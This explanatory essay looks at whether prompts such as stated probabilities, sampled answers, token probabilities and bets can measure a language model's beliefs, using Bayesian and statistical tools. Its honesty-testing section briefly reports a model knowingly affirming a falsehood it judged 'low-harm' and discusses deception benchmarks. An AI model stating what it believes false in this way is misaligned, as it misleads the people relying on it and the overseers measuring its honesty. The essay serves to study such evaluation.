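# Can prompts measure a language model's underlying beliefs?

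## What does it mean to measure a language model's belief?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given the words "New Orleans is in", a good one assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" as the next word and a low one to "banana". People now use these models for forecasts, medical decisions and simulated opinion polls, where the probability the model assigns to a claim matters. Researchers can't look that probability up, so they use prompts to measure it. They ask the model for a probability, ask it the same question two hundred times and count the answers, or offer it a bet. Any such procedure is called an *elicitation*, which includes the wording of the prompt, the format of the answer and the way the researcher interprets it. It is an open question whether different elicitations measure the same thing, and whether the model has a single underlying belief to measure.

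Some writers argue that a language model has no beliefs to measure because it only predicts the next item in a sequence. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans still track the truth in many matters because it helps them reproduce. A model might likewise track the truth because it helps predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model does, which seems right, since their argument answers an objection but gives no evidence of belief.

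### From context to next token

A model works on tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Its *context* is all the text it has before it produces the next token, including instructions, the question and whatever part of the answer it has already written. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a long chain of computations, the layers, in which later tokens take up information from earlier ones. At the end it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into *next-token probabilities*:

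p(token i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i and T is the *temperature*, a setting outside the model. To write text, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities (*sampling*), adds it to the context and runs the model again.

Temperature stretches or shrinks the gaps between scores. Suppose that at T = 1 "heads" has probability 0.8 and "tails" 0.2, or odds of 4 to 1. At T = 0.5 the odds become 16 to 1, and at T = 2 they fall to 2 to 1. At T = 0, by convention, the program always takes the top token. Temperature never changes which token is most likely, and it has little effect when the gap is large. For some prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports a gap of more than 14 between the top two scores, or odds of over a million to one.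 A 70/30 split between those two tokens would take a temperature near 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

The meaning of a model's next-token probabilities depends on how it was trained. In pretraining, developers feed the model passages from a huge body of text and adjust its parameters to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The resulting probabilities estimate how a text will continue. In *post-training*, developers turn this text predictor into an assistant, often by having people rate its answers and adjusting the model to produce more of the kind they rate highly. After that, the probabilities partly reflect how text is likely to continue and partly reflect what the raters liked.

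Probability can appear both in a language model's distribution over next tokens and in the text the model writes. The distribution exists whether or not anyone has mentioned probability. When a model writes "70%", those characters are themselves tokens that the program drew from such a distribution. Nothing in the way the model computes forces the stated probability to match the token probabilities.

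### One coin

The vocabulary for beliefs that change with evidence comes from Bayesian statistics. For example, a coin has some chance r of landing heads. Someone who knows nothing about the coin might treat every value of r between 0 and 1 as equally likely. That starting distribution is called the *prior*. Statisticians write this uniform prior as Beta(1,1).

Now the coin lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses. Bayes' rule gives the *posterior*, the distribution over r after the evidence: multiply the prior probability of each value of r by the probability of the data under that value, then rescale so that everything sums to one. With a flat prior, the result has the shape of the data term alone:

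p(r | 7 heads, 3 tails) = 1320 · r⁷ · (1 − r)³

This is the Beta(8,4) distribution. Its two parameters are the counts of heads and tails, each plus one from the prior. It peaks at 0.7, the observed share of heads, but its average is 8/12, or 2/3. One more head would turn it into Beta(9,4), because the posterior after one batch of evidence is the prior for the next.

We never observe r. To predict something observable, we average over r, weighting each value by its posterior probability. For the next toss, this gives a *predictive distribution* of 2/3 heads and 1/3 tails.

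The averaging loses information. A person who began with the same uniform prior and saw a single toss, a head, has the posterior Beta(2,1) and also predicts heads with probability 2/3. The difference shows only when more data arrive. One more head raises the predicted probability to 0.69 for Beta(8,4) and to 0.75 for Beta(2,1).

### Prompts as evidence

Models learn from examples in the context without any change to their parameters, an ability that researchers call in-context learning. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, put the highest probability on "Polish". The prompt contains no instruction to give a nationality, and "a physicist" would also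 have been a good continuation.

Their explanation starts from pretraining. Suppose that a hidden "concept" lies behind every document, such as the usual pattern of a short biography, and governs which tokens tend to follow which. A model that predicts such documents well has to work out, in effect, which concept it is dealing with. It then does the same with a prompt:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

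This is the same calculation as for the coin, with the concept in place of r and the next token in place of the next toss. Each example adds evidence, so the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. This holds as long as the concepts differ enough to outweigh the strangeness of the prompt, which jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" in a way that real biographies do not.

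According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), Xie and colleagues were the first to interpret in-context learning this way. Their proof assumes that the model has learned the pretraining distribution exactly, that the right concept is among those behind the pretraining documents, and that the documents come from hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that step between unobserved states. Their experiments used small networks and synthetic text generated by such processes. The theory only requires a model to give the outputs that the averaging would give, not to store a list of concepts and their probabilities, hence the word "implicit". Researchers have since tested whether the predictions of large models fit the idea.

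### What "the underlying posterior" can refer to

Someone who says that prompts reveal a model's underlying posterior could have several different objects in mind.

Most literally, a model's belief is **a distribution over hidden causes**, such as Beta(8,4) over the coin's bias or the weights on concepts in the theory of Xie and colleagues. This distribution determines every prediction the model would make, now and after further evidence. Researchers can sometimes ask for it directly. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) give models simulated measurements of an invented protein, ask them to assign probabilities to its possible classes, and compare these with the answer from Bayes' rule. When the prompt can't list the possible causes, researchers have to infer the distribution from the model's predictions. A single prediction isn't enough to identify it, because different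 distributions, such as Beta(8,4) and Beta(2,1), can give the same probability for the next flip.

Others mean **a predictive distribution over outcomes**, such as a 2/3 probability of heads, which has the advantage that it can be checked against what happens. But the outcomes must be specified, because next-token probabilities are a distribution over text, which can differ from the model's distribution over the events the text describes. A model could put 0.9 on "heads" after "the coin landed" because writers mention heads more often, yet treat heads and tails as equally likely in everything else it does.

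The third object is **a single degree of belief that explains behaviour**, or *latent belief*. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 differently framed requests to a model about each of many cases, for instance patients in a screening task for kidney disease. For each case they infer one number z between 0 and 1 that should account for all 16 responses. For yes-or-no decisions the link is

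logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x))

so that, with β positive, a higher z always makes "yes" more likely, while α and β absorb how cautious and how decisive the model is under that particular wording. When the request is for a probability, the answers should scatter around z itself. The number z need not be written anywhere inside the model. It earns the name of belief by predicting what the model does, in line with the interpretationist view in philosophy, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires just in case its actions are well predicted by supposing that it is rational and has them.

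A lookup table can have a predictive distribution and a latent belief without having a posterior over r. Suppose its entry for a coin with 7 heads in 10 tosses is "2/3", and this entry determines how it answers every question and whether it accepts each bet. The table then has a predictive distribution for the next toss, and a latent belief that fits its behaviour perfectly, but after an eleventh toss it would have no entry to use.

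Another question is whose belief is being measured. According to Smolin and Wilder, it could belong to the base model, to one running instance of it with a particular context, or to something in between, such as the model in a certain persona. The instance is the natural starting point for measurement. The same model should answer differently when the context contains 3 heads instead of 7, so any belief that a prompt reveals is a belief given that context, which includes the question itself.

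### How researchers ask

The table shows the main ways to elicit a model's belief, applied to one case. Each prompt begins with "A coin of unknown bias has landed heads 7 times in 10 tosses."

| Elicitation | Sample prompt | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | "What is the probability that the next toss lands heads? Give a number from 0 to 1." | One number in the text, such as 0.67 |
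| Stated distribution | "Give the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 heads in the next two tosses." | A full set of probabilities, such as 0.13, 0.41, 0.46; other prompts ask for parameters, such as Beta(8,4) |
| Option probabilities | "Will the next toss land heads or tails? Answer with one word." | The next-token probabilities of "heads" and "tails", which the researcher rescales to sum to one |
| Sampled frequencies | The same one-word question, 200 times, each time in a fresh context | The share of each answer, such as 134 heads and 66 tails |
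| Series in one context | "Continue the record with the next 20 tosses." | A sequence in which each answer can depend on the ones before it |
| Bet or decision | "A ticket pays one dollar if the next toss lands heads. Would you buy it for 60 cents?" | Yes or no, which at best places the belief above or below 0.60 |

To rescale the option probabilities, the researcher divides each one by their sum. If "heads" has probability 0.60, "tails" has 0.30 and the remaining 0.10 lies on other openings such as "The", dividing by 0.90 gives 2/3 and 1/3. This requires access to the probabilities, and researchers often get only some of them. Jang and colleagues, for example, worked from the twenty most probable tokens.

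Papers use different names for these measures. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of behavioural-science tasks for models, calls a stated distribution "verbalized" and one formed from sampled frequencies "simulated". It also matters whether the questions share a context, because the model can then adjust each answer to those it has already given. Filbry and colleagues ask for the probabilities of related events both in separate chats and together in one chat.

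Bets have the longest history as a measure of belief, but they are the hardest measure to justify for language models. Classically, a person who gives an event probability q will pay up to q for a ticket worth 1 if it happens. Scoring rules also use payments, but to reward accurate stated probabilities. For example, a forecaster who announces x might receive 1 − (1 − x)² if the event happens and 1 − x² if it doesn't. A forecaster who wants the highest expected payment then does best by announcing exactly the probability he or she believes. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that both methods work because people want the money. A researcher can only describe a bet to a model, because the model cannot receive a payment, and it is unclear whether it would care about one.

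Smolin and Wilder can accept that, because they only need the responses to be predictable from z. They phrase the same decision in three ways: act if the probability exceeds 33%; act given that a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm; take a bet at 2 to 1. Anyone who maximises expected value would make the same choice in all three, so a model that doesn't is reacting to the framing.

### What hangs on it: tests of honesty

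A test for lying must first measure what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is intended to make someone accept it as true. By this definition, a model that sincerely repeats a mistake is inaccurate but honest. Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples includes a prompt that pressures the model to say something false. The evaluators also ask about the same fact neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers conflict, they record "no belief" and cannot count the model's response under pressure as a lie.

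This treats belief as something a model either has or lacks. If a model's neutral answers were independent and "yes" 60% of the time, all three would match in 28% of cases (0.6³ + 0.4³). The benchmark would then credit an undecided model with a settled belief, unless the indirect questions revealed the indecision. If the model then happened to give the opposite answer to the pressure prompt, the benchmark would record a lie.

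Developers use the scores to judge their own models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) adds a second honesty score that counts only cases where the evaluators could identify what the model knew. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 has a lower MASK honesty rate than the other Claude models released since Claude Mythos Preview. The evidence of dishonesty there comes from the reasoning the model writes before answering as well as from the neutral questions. In that reasoning, the model recognises that a claim is false, such as the claim that the moon landing was faked, and then goes along with the request because it considers the falsehood "low-harm".

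Other cases are less clear. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming this. This did not happen when they told Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen. They conclude that the plain instruction probably changed what the model believed about itself. If so, a benchmark that compared "I am Qwen" with Gemini's answer in a neutral chat would count the claim as a lie even though Gemini believed it.

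## Must different readouts of one belief agree?

Suppose a model has one degree of belief that a coin will land heads next. Its stated probability, its option probabilities and the share of heads in two hundred of its answers may still differ, even though all three are readouts of that belief. A difference between them therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has no single belief.

Different readouts of one belief must agree only if four further premises hold. The prompts must ask about the same event, and their wording must carry no evidence about it. Each output must report the belief faithfully, and the researcher must know how much the results would vary by chance. So when two readouts disagree, at least one of these premises is false, or the model has no single belief about the event. The researcher has to show that all four premises hold before concluding that the model has no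 single belief.

### Different events, leading questions and noise

Similar prompts can elicit probabilities of different events. Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.3. It answers "no" when asked whether it will rain, and "0.7" when asked how confident it is in that answer. When asked for the probability of rain, it answers "0.3". The two numbers are consistent, because 0.7 is the probability that "no" is right.

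Option probabilities have a deeper version of this problem. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) point out that a *credence*, or degree of belief, attaches to a proposition, while an output probability attaches to a token. They look for a principle for deriving credences from output probabilities, using the question "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" Equating the credence with the probability of "Yes" leaves out the probability on "yes", "sure" and "absolutely". Adding up the probabilities of all the affirmative words includes these, but irrelevant words like "triangle" still have some probability, so the totals for yes and no don't sum to one. The usual remedy is to divide each total by the sum of the two. But this excludes "probably" and "unsure" along with "triangle", even though those two words express an attitude to the claim. Keeling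 and Street see no obvious way to combine a 70% chance of "Yes" and a 12% chance of "probably" into one number.

The wording of a question can also be evidence. Suppose that in a model's training text, people ask "Isn't it true that...?" twice as often about true claims as about false ones. If the model's belief in a claim is 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1, then by Bayes' rule that phrase should double the odds, which raises the belief to 0.75. A neutral prompt and a leading one would then produce different answers even if the model reported its belief accurately both times.

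Some disagreement is just chance. If a model answers "heads" with probability 0.6 and a researcher collects 20 answers, the share of heads has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or about 0.11. Two batches of 20 from the same prompt will often differ by 0.15 or more. With 200 answers, the standard error falls to about 0.035. Researchers can measure this chance variation, called the *noise floor*, by repeating an elicitation and comparing the results. A gap between two different elicitations means little unless it clearly exceeds that floor.

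### Report functions

That leaves the premise of faithful reporting, which is where most of the trouble lies. Economists who study people have a notation for it. Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021), in *Experimental methods*, write p for the probability a person really holds and r for the one he or she reports. The aim is to get r = p or, failing that, a report from which the researcher can work out p. For language models we can write

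rⱼ = gⱼ(p) + noiseⱼ

where j labels the elicitation and r is now the reading, not the coin's bias. The *report function* gⱼ is the rule, possibly a distorting one, that turns the belief into that kind of output. The noise averages zero.

Take a belief of 0.6 in heads. Let the stated probability be faithful, so that the model writes 0.60, and let the option probabilities at temperature 1 be 0.6 and 0.4. The researcher happens to sample answers at temperature 1/3. This cubes the odds, which go from 1.5 to 3.375, and the sampled frequency of heads settles at 3.375/4.375, or 0.77. For any temperature T above zero the report function is

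g(p) = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

At temperature 0, which programmers call greedy decoding, the answer is "heads" every time.

| Belief in heads | Stated probability | Sampled frequency, T = 1/3 | Sampled frequency, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.999 | 1 |

All three numbers come from one belief, though someone who saw only the middle row might conclude that the model contradicts itself. The researcher can undo the distortion at T = 1/3 by taking the cube root of the odds, which turns 0.77 back into 0.6. No calculation can undo the distortion from greedy decoding, because every belief above one half gives the same result.

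Other sampling settings distort sampled frequencies in the same way. Top-p sampling, for example, draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, that set contains only "heads", so the sampled frequency of "heads" is again 1, even at temperature 1.

Keeling and Street question how answers that depend on the temperature, which the user chooses, could reveal a belief that would have to belong to the model. They suggest sampling at the temperature used in training, typically 1, without excluding any tokens. This removes the distortion that other settings introduce. But they add that even under these settings, nobody has given a positive reason to expect answer frequencies to track a belief.

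The second complaint seems more serious. The example above assumed that the option probabilities at temperature 1 equal the belief, and post-training gives a reason to doubt that. If raters like decisive answers, a model might learn to answer "heads" 95% of the time even when its belief in heads is 0.6. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that fine-tuning could also teach a model to state systematically distorted probabilities.

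### Three strengths of agreement

How much agreement a single belief implies depends on what we are willing to assume about g and about the noise.

The strictest form of agreement requires both readouts to give equal values. If g is the identity for both elicitations, the readings from each average to p, so the two averages must match. One case is enough to test this, and any gap larger than the noise floor refutes it. The coin example fails the test even though it involves only one belief by construction.

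If we assume only that each g is increasing, the readouts should rank cases in the same order. Suppose the model believes patient A is more likely than patient B to have kidney disease. Then g₁(p_A) > g₁(p_B) and g₂(p_A) > g₂(p_B), so apart from noise both elicitations put A above B. Plotting one readout against the other gives a rising curve, though not necessarily the diagonal. Greedy decoding is a borderline case because it can produce ties, but it cannot reverse an order. The test needs many cases, and each g must stay the same across them. If a model hedges about children but speaks plainly about adults, its readouts could mix up the order even when it has a single, sound belief about each patient.

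Some report functions aren't even increasing. Ask a model how sure it is of its yes-or-no answer, and a faithful reply is the larger of p and 1 − p. Beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8 both give 0.8. The ranking no longer matches that of the stated probabilities, yet p still explains both. What remains is mutual predictability through p alone, or *conditional independence*:

Pr(r₁, r₂ | p) = Pr(r₁ | p) · Pr(r₂ | p)

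Once we know p, one output gives no further information about the other. Nobody observes p, so the test has to be indirect. Across many cases the independent noise drops out of the covariance, which leaves

Cov(r₁, r₂) = Cov(g₁(p), g₂(p))

If the report functions are straight lines with slopes b₁, b₂ and so on, this equals b₁b₂Var(p). With four elicitations it follows that

Cov(r₁, r₂) · Cov(r₃, r₄) = Cov(r₁, r₃) · Cov(r₂, r₄)

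because both sides equal b₁b₂b₃b₄Var(p)². A researcher can check that without knowing p or any of the slopes. If r₁ and r₂ both come from offers of a bet and move together more than the equation allows, they probably share something besides the belief, such as a dislike of gambling that is stronger in some cases than in others.

Conditional independence restricts the report functions the least, but it isn't simply a weaker version of the other two conditions. Two prompts can both average exactly p and still violate it by erring in the same direction on the same cases.

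It also becomes empty if g can be any function. Smolin and Wilder, who infer a latent belief from 16 responses per case, warn that with flexible enough functions a single number can encode arbitrary behaviour. For example, 16 unrelated yes-or-no answers can be written as the binary digits of one number between 0 and 1. If g₁ reads off the first digit, g₂ the second, and so on, the number predicts every answer perfectly, but it would be silly to call it a belief. Requiring each g to be increasing rules this out.

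### Why agreement doesn't prove a shared belief

Many web pages give the chance of heads as 50%. A model that had memorised this could write 0.5 for any coin, split its sampled answers evenly between heads and tails, and take any bet at better than even odds. These readouts would agree, but they would stay at 0.5 whether the prompt reported 7 heads in 10 tosses or 3, so they wouldn't express a belief about that coin. A better test is to change the evidence and check whether all the readouts move together.

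Shared bias is harder to catch. If two wordings both add 0.15 to a belief of 0.6, they agree on 0.75 and are both wrong. Adding more prompts with the same bias only makes the result look more reliable. The shared bias may also vary from case to case, for example if a model leans towards "yes" when the patient's record is long. If that bias is independent of p, the covariance of the two readings becomes Cov(g₁(p), g₂(p)) + Var(bias), so the answers can correlate strongly even if p hardly varies.

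Yamin and colleagues test whether a model's decisions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. If, among patients to whom a model assigns a 0.3 probability of illness, those it chooses to treat turn out to be ill more often than the rest, the model has used information it didn't report. Formally, the decision and the true outcome should be independent given the stated probability. But they point out that an agent that states a random number and then acts at random fully satisfies this condition, so they also require that the choices shift systematically as the stated probability rises.

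A single, consistent quantity that responds to evidence might still not be the model's belief. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of measuring whether "most Westerners believe this sentence". A model that tracked popular opinion could answer consistently however a question was worded, and researchers might mistake its estimate of what people think for its own view.

### What would make the quantity a belief?

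Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a representation inside the model, meaning a pattern in its activations that a researcher can decode, rather than for its answers directly. *Accuracy* requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on matters the model ought to know about, since otherwise they couldn't help explain its success. *Coherence* requires them to roughly obey the rules of probability, extend to combinations of sentences and survive rephrasing. Researchers can check coherence without knowing the truth. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities of even and odd should still sum to one. *Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, such as cities and numbers.

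The fourth criterion, *use*, is that the model relies on the representation when it produces its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that has to recommend something to carry in the rain. Suppose a researcher edits the model's activations so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper, it was using that representation.

All four criteria come in degrees, and none is enough alone. Agreement between reworded questions is one part of coherence, so it is some evidence of a belief but not proof. Disagreement between readouts doesn't prove that the model lacks the belief, because outputs depend on more than beliefs. For example, a deceptive model needs accurate beliefs as much as an honest one does, but the way it turns those beliefs into reports will be very different.

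Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if supposing that it is rational and has that belief predicts its actions well. They don't need to find anything inside the system. Smolin and Wilder take this definition from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that very simple creatures could meet it and that it doesn't require consciousness or intelligence. Distorted readouts are not a problem for this view as long as the distortion is regular.

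On this view, a model's behaviour doesn't determine the scale of its beliefs. If one set of beliefs and report functions fits the behaviour, then transforming all the beliefs by an increasing function and building the inverse into every g gives exactly the same predictions. When the stated probability is 0.60 and the sampled one is 0.77, the belief could be 0.60 and the sampled figure too high, or it could be 0.77 and the stated figure too low. Knowing the temperature doesn't settle this, because temperature links the samples to the option probabilities and not to the belief. Smolin and Wilder fix the scale by adopting the reasonable convention that stated probabilities scatter around the belief itself.

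An interpretationist could reply that assuming rationality fixes the scale, because a rational agent that wants money reveals its probabilities through its bets. This reply works to the extent that a model treats the described stakes as real.

Philosophers disagree about whether to trust behaviour or internals more. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs in a language model. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think the methods for examining internals are fragile and would start from behaviour instead. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both, treating dispositions to act as a separate question from internal representation. They argue that language models satisfy key conditions from several theories of representation.

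Sceptics doubt that these readouts reflect a fact about the model. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan argues that every question put to a bare model amounts to asking which words are likely to come next. Hattiangadi and Schoubye go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), arguing that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning and that models lack those intentions. If they are right, a written "0.60" doesn't report anything. Keeling and Street are milder sceptics who find it plausible that models have credences, but consider the evidence inconclusive and warn that current methods might miss the credences even if they exist.

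These positions matter less for measurement than one might expect, because numbers without literal meaning can still rank patients in the same order as a model's decisions do. Keeling and Street look for a link between tokens and credences that would make their values equal. The failure to find one doesn't rule out equal ranking or conditional independence. A more serious objection would be that each prompt sets off its own computation and no common quantity connects the results. That view can be tested, because if it were true, there would be no reason to expect the rankings to match.

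### Answers that the question creates

The beliefs researchers get from people also depend on the method, and often break the rules of probability. This is the speaker's best point in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Jessica, 2026), a satirical blog post. The speaker retreats from "beliefs" to "subjective distributions" and eventually to "pseudo-probability vectors" while the audience objects to every term.

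The survey by Charness and colleagues supports this. People may not be aware of their own beliefs, and asking about them can change what people do next. Researchers who study models can avoid this second problem by putting the belief question and the decision in separate contexts, as Yamin and colleagues do. In several of the experiments the survey covers, players chose the best action given their own stated beliefs only about 60 to 80% of the time. Charness and colleagues also describe someone who knows that a die is biased and truthfully says so, but bets as if it were fair because the arithmetic is easier, so the bets don't reveal what that person believes.

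Sometimes an answer may not exist until somebody asks the question. In *The construction of preference*, Slovic describes the view, drawn from two decades of research on decisions, that people often construct their preferences as they answer. The evidence includes preference reversals, such as the classic case in which people choose a good chance of a small prize over a small chance of a large one, but then demand a higher price to sell the second. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, conclude that measuring preferences is more like building them than uncovering ones that already exist.

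This work is about what people want, and it applies to beliefs only by analogy. A language model computes every answer afresh from the context, which resembles constructing a preference when asked, but answers computed afresh can still be consistent. A pocket calculator computes 17 × 24 afresh each time and always gets 408. Preference reversals are such strong evidence of construction because people rank the same options in opposite orders when asked two equivalent questions. If a model's probabilities reversed order in this way, well beyond the noise floor, no single belief with fixed, increasing report functions could account for it.

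## How can unlike answers be turned into comparable predictions?

To compare a written "0.67" with a refused bet, a researcher has to turn both into probabilities of the same event. For the coin that landed heads 7 times in 10 tosses, suppose that different prompts produce these five answers:

- a stated probability of 0.67 that the next toss lands heads
- a stated distribution, Beta(8,4), for the coin's bias
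- "heads" in 41 of 50 separate runs
- next-token probabilities of 0.55 for "heads" and 0.05 for "tails"
- a decision to accept an even bet on heads but refuse a bet that risks 4 dollars to win 1

The researcher fixes a set of outcomes, writes a rule for turning each kind of answer into a prediction about those outcomes, applies the rules, and chooses how to measure the distance between the predictions. Every step except the arithmetic involves assumptions that can change how far apart the answers look.

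### Fixing the outcomes

The *common predictive space* is the fixed set of observable outcomes. These outcomes must not overlap and must cover everything that can happen, so that their probabilities sum to one. For the coin, the smallest such space is heads or tails on the next toss.

Comparing predictions for only the next toss hides some differences. Beta(8,4) and Beta(2,1) give the same probability of heads on the next toss, but different probabilities for longer runs. The chance that the next ten tosses all land heads is 17% under Beta(2,1) and 5.5% under Beta(8,4), so a researcher who wants to know how firmly a model holds its view should include longer runs among the outcomes. But some answers can't be converted into predictions about longer runs. A bet on the next toss doesn't show what the model predicts for the next ten, so if one elicitation yields only that bet, all the elicitations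 can be compared only on the next toss.

We could compare beliefs about the bias r itself instead of predictions, which might seem more natural. Statisticians have faced the same choice when interviewing human experts to get a prior for a Bayesian model. They can ask the expert about the model's parameters (*structural elicitation*) or about outcomes that someone could observe (*predictive elicitation*). Winkler, Smiths and Kulkarni (1978), in *Adaptive Forecasting Models Based on Predictive Distributions*, asked for outcomes because the models and their parameters are hard to think about intuitively. A doctor may have a good idea how many of 100 similar patients will recover but no opinion about a regression coefficient. The review by Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), *Prior knowledge elicitation*, quotes a 1980 paper by Kadane and co-authors on parameters: "even experienced observers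 have trouble answering questions on their beliefs about them".

There were other reasons to ask experts about outcomes rather than parameters. *Expert-elicitation method for non-parametric joint priors using normalizing flows* (2024) points out that questions about parameters tie the answers to one statistical model. Predicted outcomes can be used with any model. Experts also rarely think about how two regression coefficients are correlated, but their predictions for several patients reveal the correlation indirectly. In 1998, Kadane and Wolfson made an exception to the preference for outcomes for economists, who are used to thinking in parameters.

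Language models may be more like the economists, since a model can write Beta(8,4) by applying a textbook formula it has learned. That is a reason to convert Beta(8,4) into a prediction and check whether the model's other answers match it.

Predictive elicitation has a cost for statisticians that it doesn't have here. Parameters θ and outcomes y are linked by

p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) · p(θ) dθ

A prior p(θ) can be converted into predictions p(y) by averaging over θ. Recovering the prior from the predictions is an ill-posed problem, because very different priors can give nearly the same predictions. Statisticians have to do this because they want the prior, and *elicito* (2025), a software package for this work, treats it as a separate translation task. Someone who only wants to compare a language model's answers can convert them all into predictions without recovering a prior.

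A standard from research on humans also applies to language models. Garthwaite, Kadane and O'Hagan (2005), in *Statistical methods for eliciting probability distributions*, consider an elicitation successful if it faithfully represents the person's opinion, whether or not the opinion is true. By that standard, an answer of 0.9 for the probability that a fair coin lands heads can accurately measure a mistaken belief.

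### A rule for each kind of answer

**Stated probabilities** need no conversion because 0.67 for heads leaves 0.33 for tails. If the number changes from run to run, the researcher needs a model of that variation. Smolin and Wilder treat each stated number as a draw from the distribution Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ). Its mean, z, is the latent belief, and a larger φ makes the distribution narrower. With z = 0.67 and φ = 20, the stated numbers would have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the average of many would approach 0.67.

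**Stated parameters** have to be averaged through a likelihood, the rule that gives the probability of each outcome for each value of the parameter. If the tosses are independent and share one bias r, then

P(heads) = ∫ r · p(r) dr = a / (a + b) for Beta(a, b)

which for Beta(8,4) is the familiar 2/3, or 0.667. The researcher supplies the likelihood, and a model that suspected a trick coin might not accept it. The researcher also has to know whether the stated distribution already includes the ten tosses. Updating Beta(8,4) on them a second time would give Beta(15,7) and a probability of 0.68. The error is small here because the same evidence mostly narrows the distribution, but it would be much larger over long runs of tosses.

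When several prompts produce several distributions, the combined prediction depends on whether the researcher averages the distributions' predictions or their parameters. Suppose one wording yields Beta(8,4) and another Beta(1,3). Averaging their predictions gives (0.667 + 0.25)/2 = 0.46, while averaging their parameters gives Beta(4.5, 3.5), which predicts 0.56. The first method weights each wording equally. The second gives more weight to the narrower distribution, which the researcher may not want.

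Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, combine whole distributions. They use language models in place of human experts to set priors for simple medical prediction models. They describe each task in 100 different wordings, ask for the mean and standard deviation of each coefficient, and mix the 100 resulting normal distributions with random weights. They also try to recover a language model's implicit parameters from its predictions, which is harder. Mikkola and colleagues' review advises against asking people for variances, which people interpret poorly. That advice may not apply to language models, which Capstick and colleagues expect to know how to parametrise a normal distribution.

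**Quantiles** are values that the unknown quantity has a given chance of falling below. Suppose the model says that the coin's bias has a 25% chance of being below 0.58, a 50% chance of being below 0.68 and a 75% chance of being below 0.76. These three points leave most of the distribution open. The simplest remedy is to join them with straight lines. If F(x) is the probability of a value below x, then between two neighbouring points

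F(x) = qᵢ + (qᵢ₊₁ − qᵢ) · (x − xᵢ) / (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)

where qᵢ is the stated probability of a value below xᵢ. The probability of a range is the difference between F at its two ends. With 0 and 1 as the outer limits, the average bias comes to 0.63, and so does the probability of heads.

The researcher could instead choose a family of curves and fit the one whose quartiles come closest to the stated ones. Mikkola and colleagues describe this as the dominant approach with human experts. A beta distribution fitted to these quartiles is almost exactly Beta(8,4), whose mean is 0.67. The straight lines give a lower mean because they spread a quarter of the probability evenly between 0 and 0.58.

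**Samples** become frequencies, usually with a little smoothing:

p(k) = (nₖ + c) / (n + cK)

Here nₖ is the number of times answer k appeared, n is the number of runs, K is the number of possible answers and c is a small constant. With c = 0, the 41 heads in 50 runs give 0.82. With c = 1, they give 42/52, or 0.81, which is what a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the frequency would predict. Smoothing matters most when an answer never appears. Fifty heads in 50 runs would give a raw frequency of 1, which some distance measures can't handle, but a smoothed frequency of 0.98 with c = 1.

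The same formula works when a model writes a series of answers in one context. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked models to write 30 answers in a row and counted how often each letter appeared. These letters aren't independent, so the usual standard error doesn't apply.

**Option probabilities** need the rescaling already described, after the researcher has added up variants such as "heads" and "Heads":

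p(k) = qₖ / M, where M = Σⱼ qⱼ

In the example, M is 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.60, so heads gets 0.55/0.60, or 0.917. This assumes the remaining 0.40 would have split between heads and tails in the same proportion. Researchers should report M next to the result, because 0.917 is less informative when it is based on 60% of the probability than on 99%.

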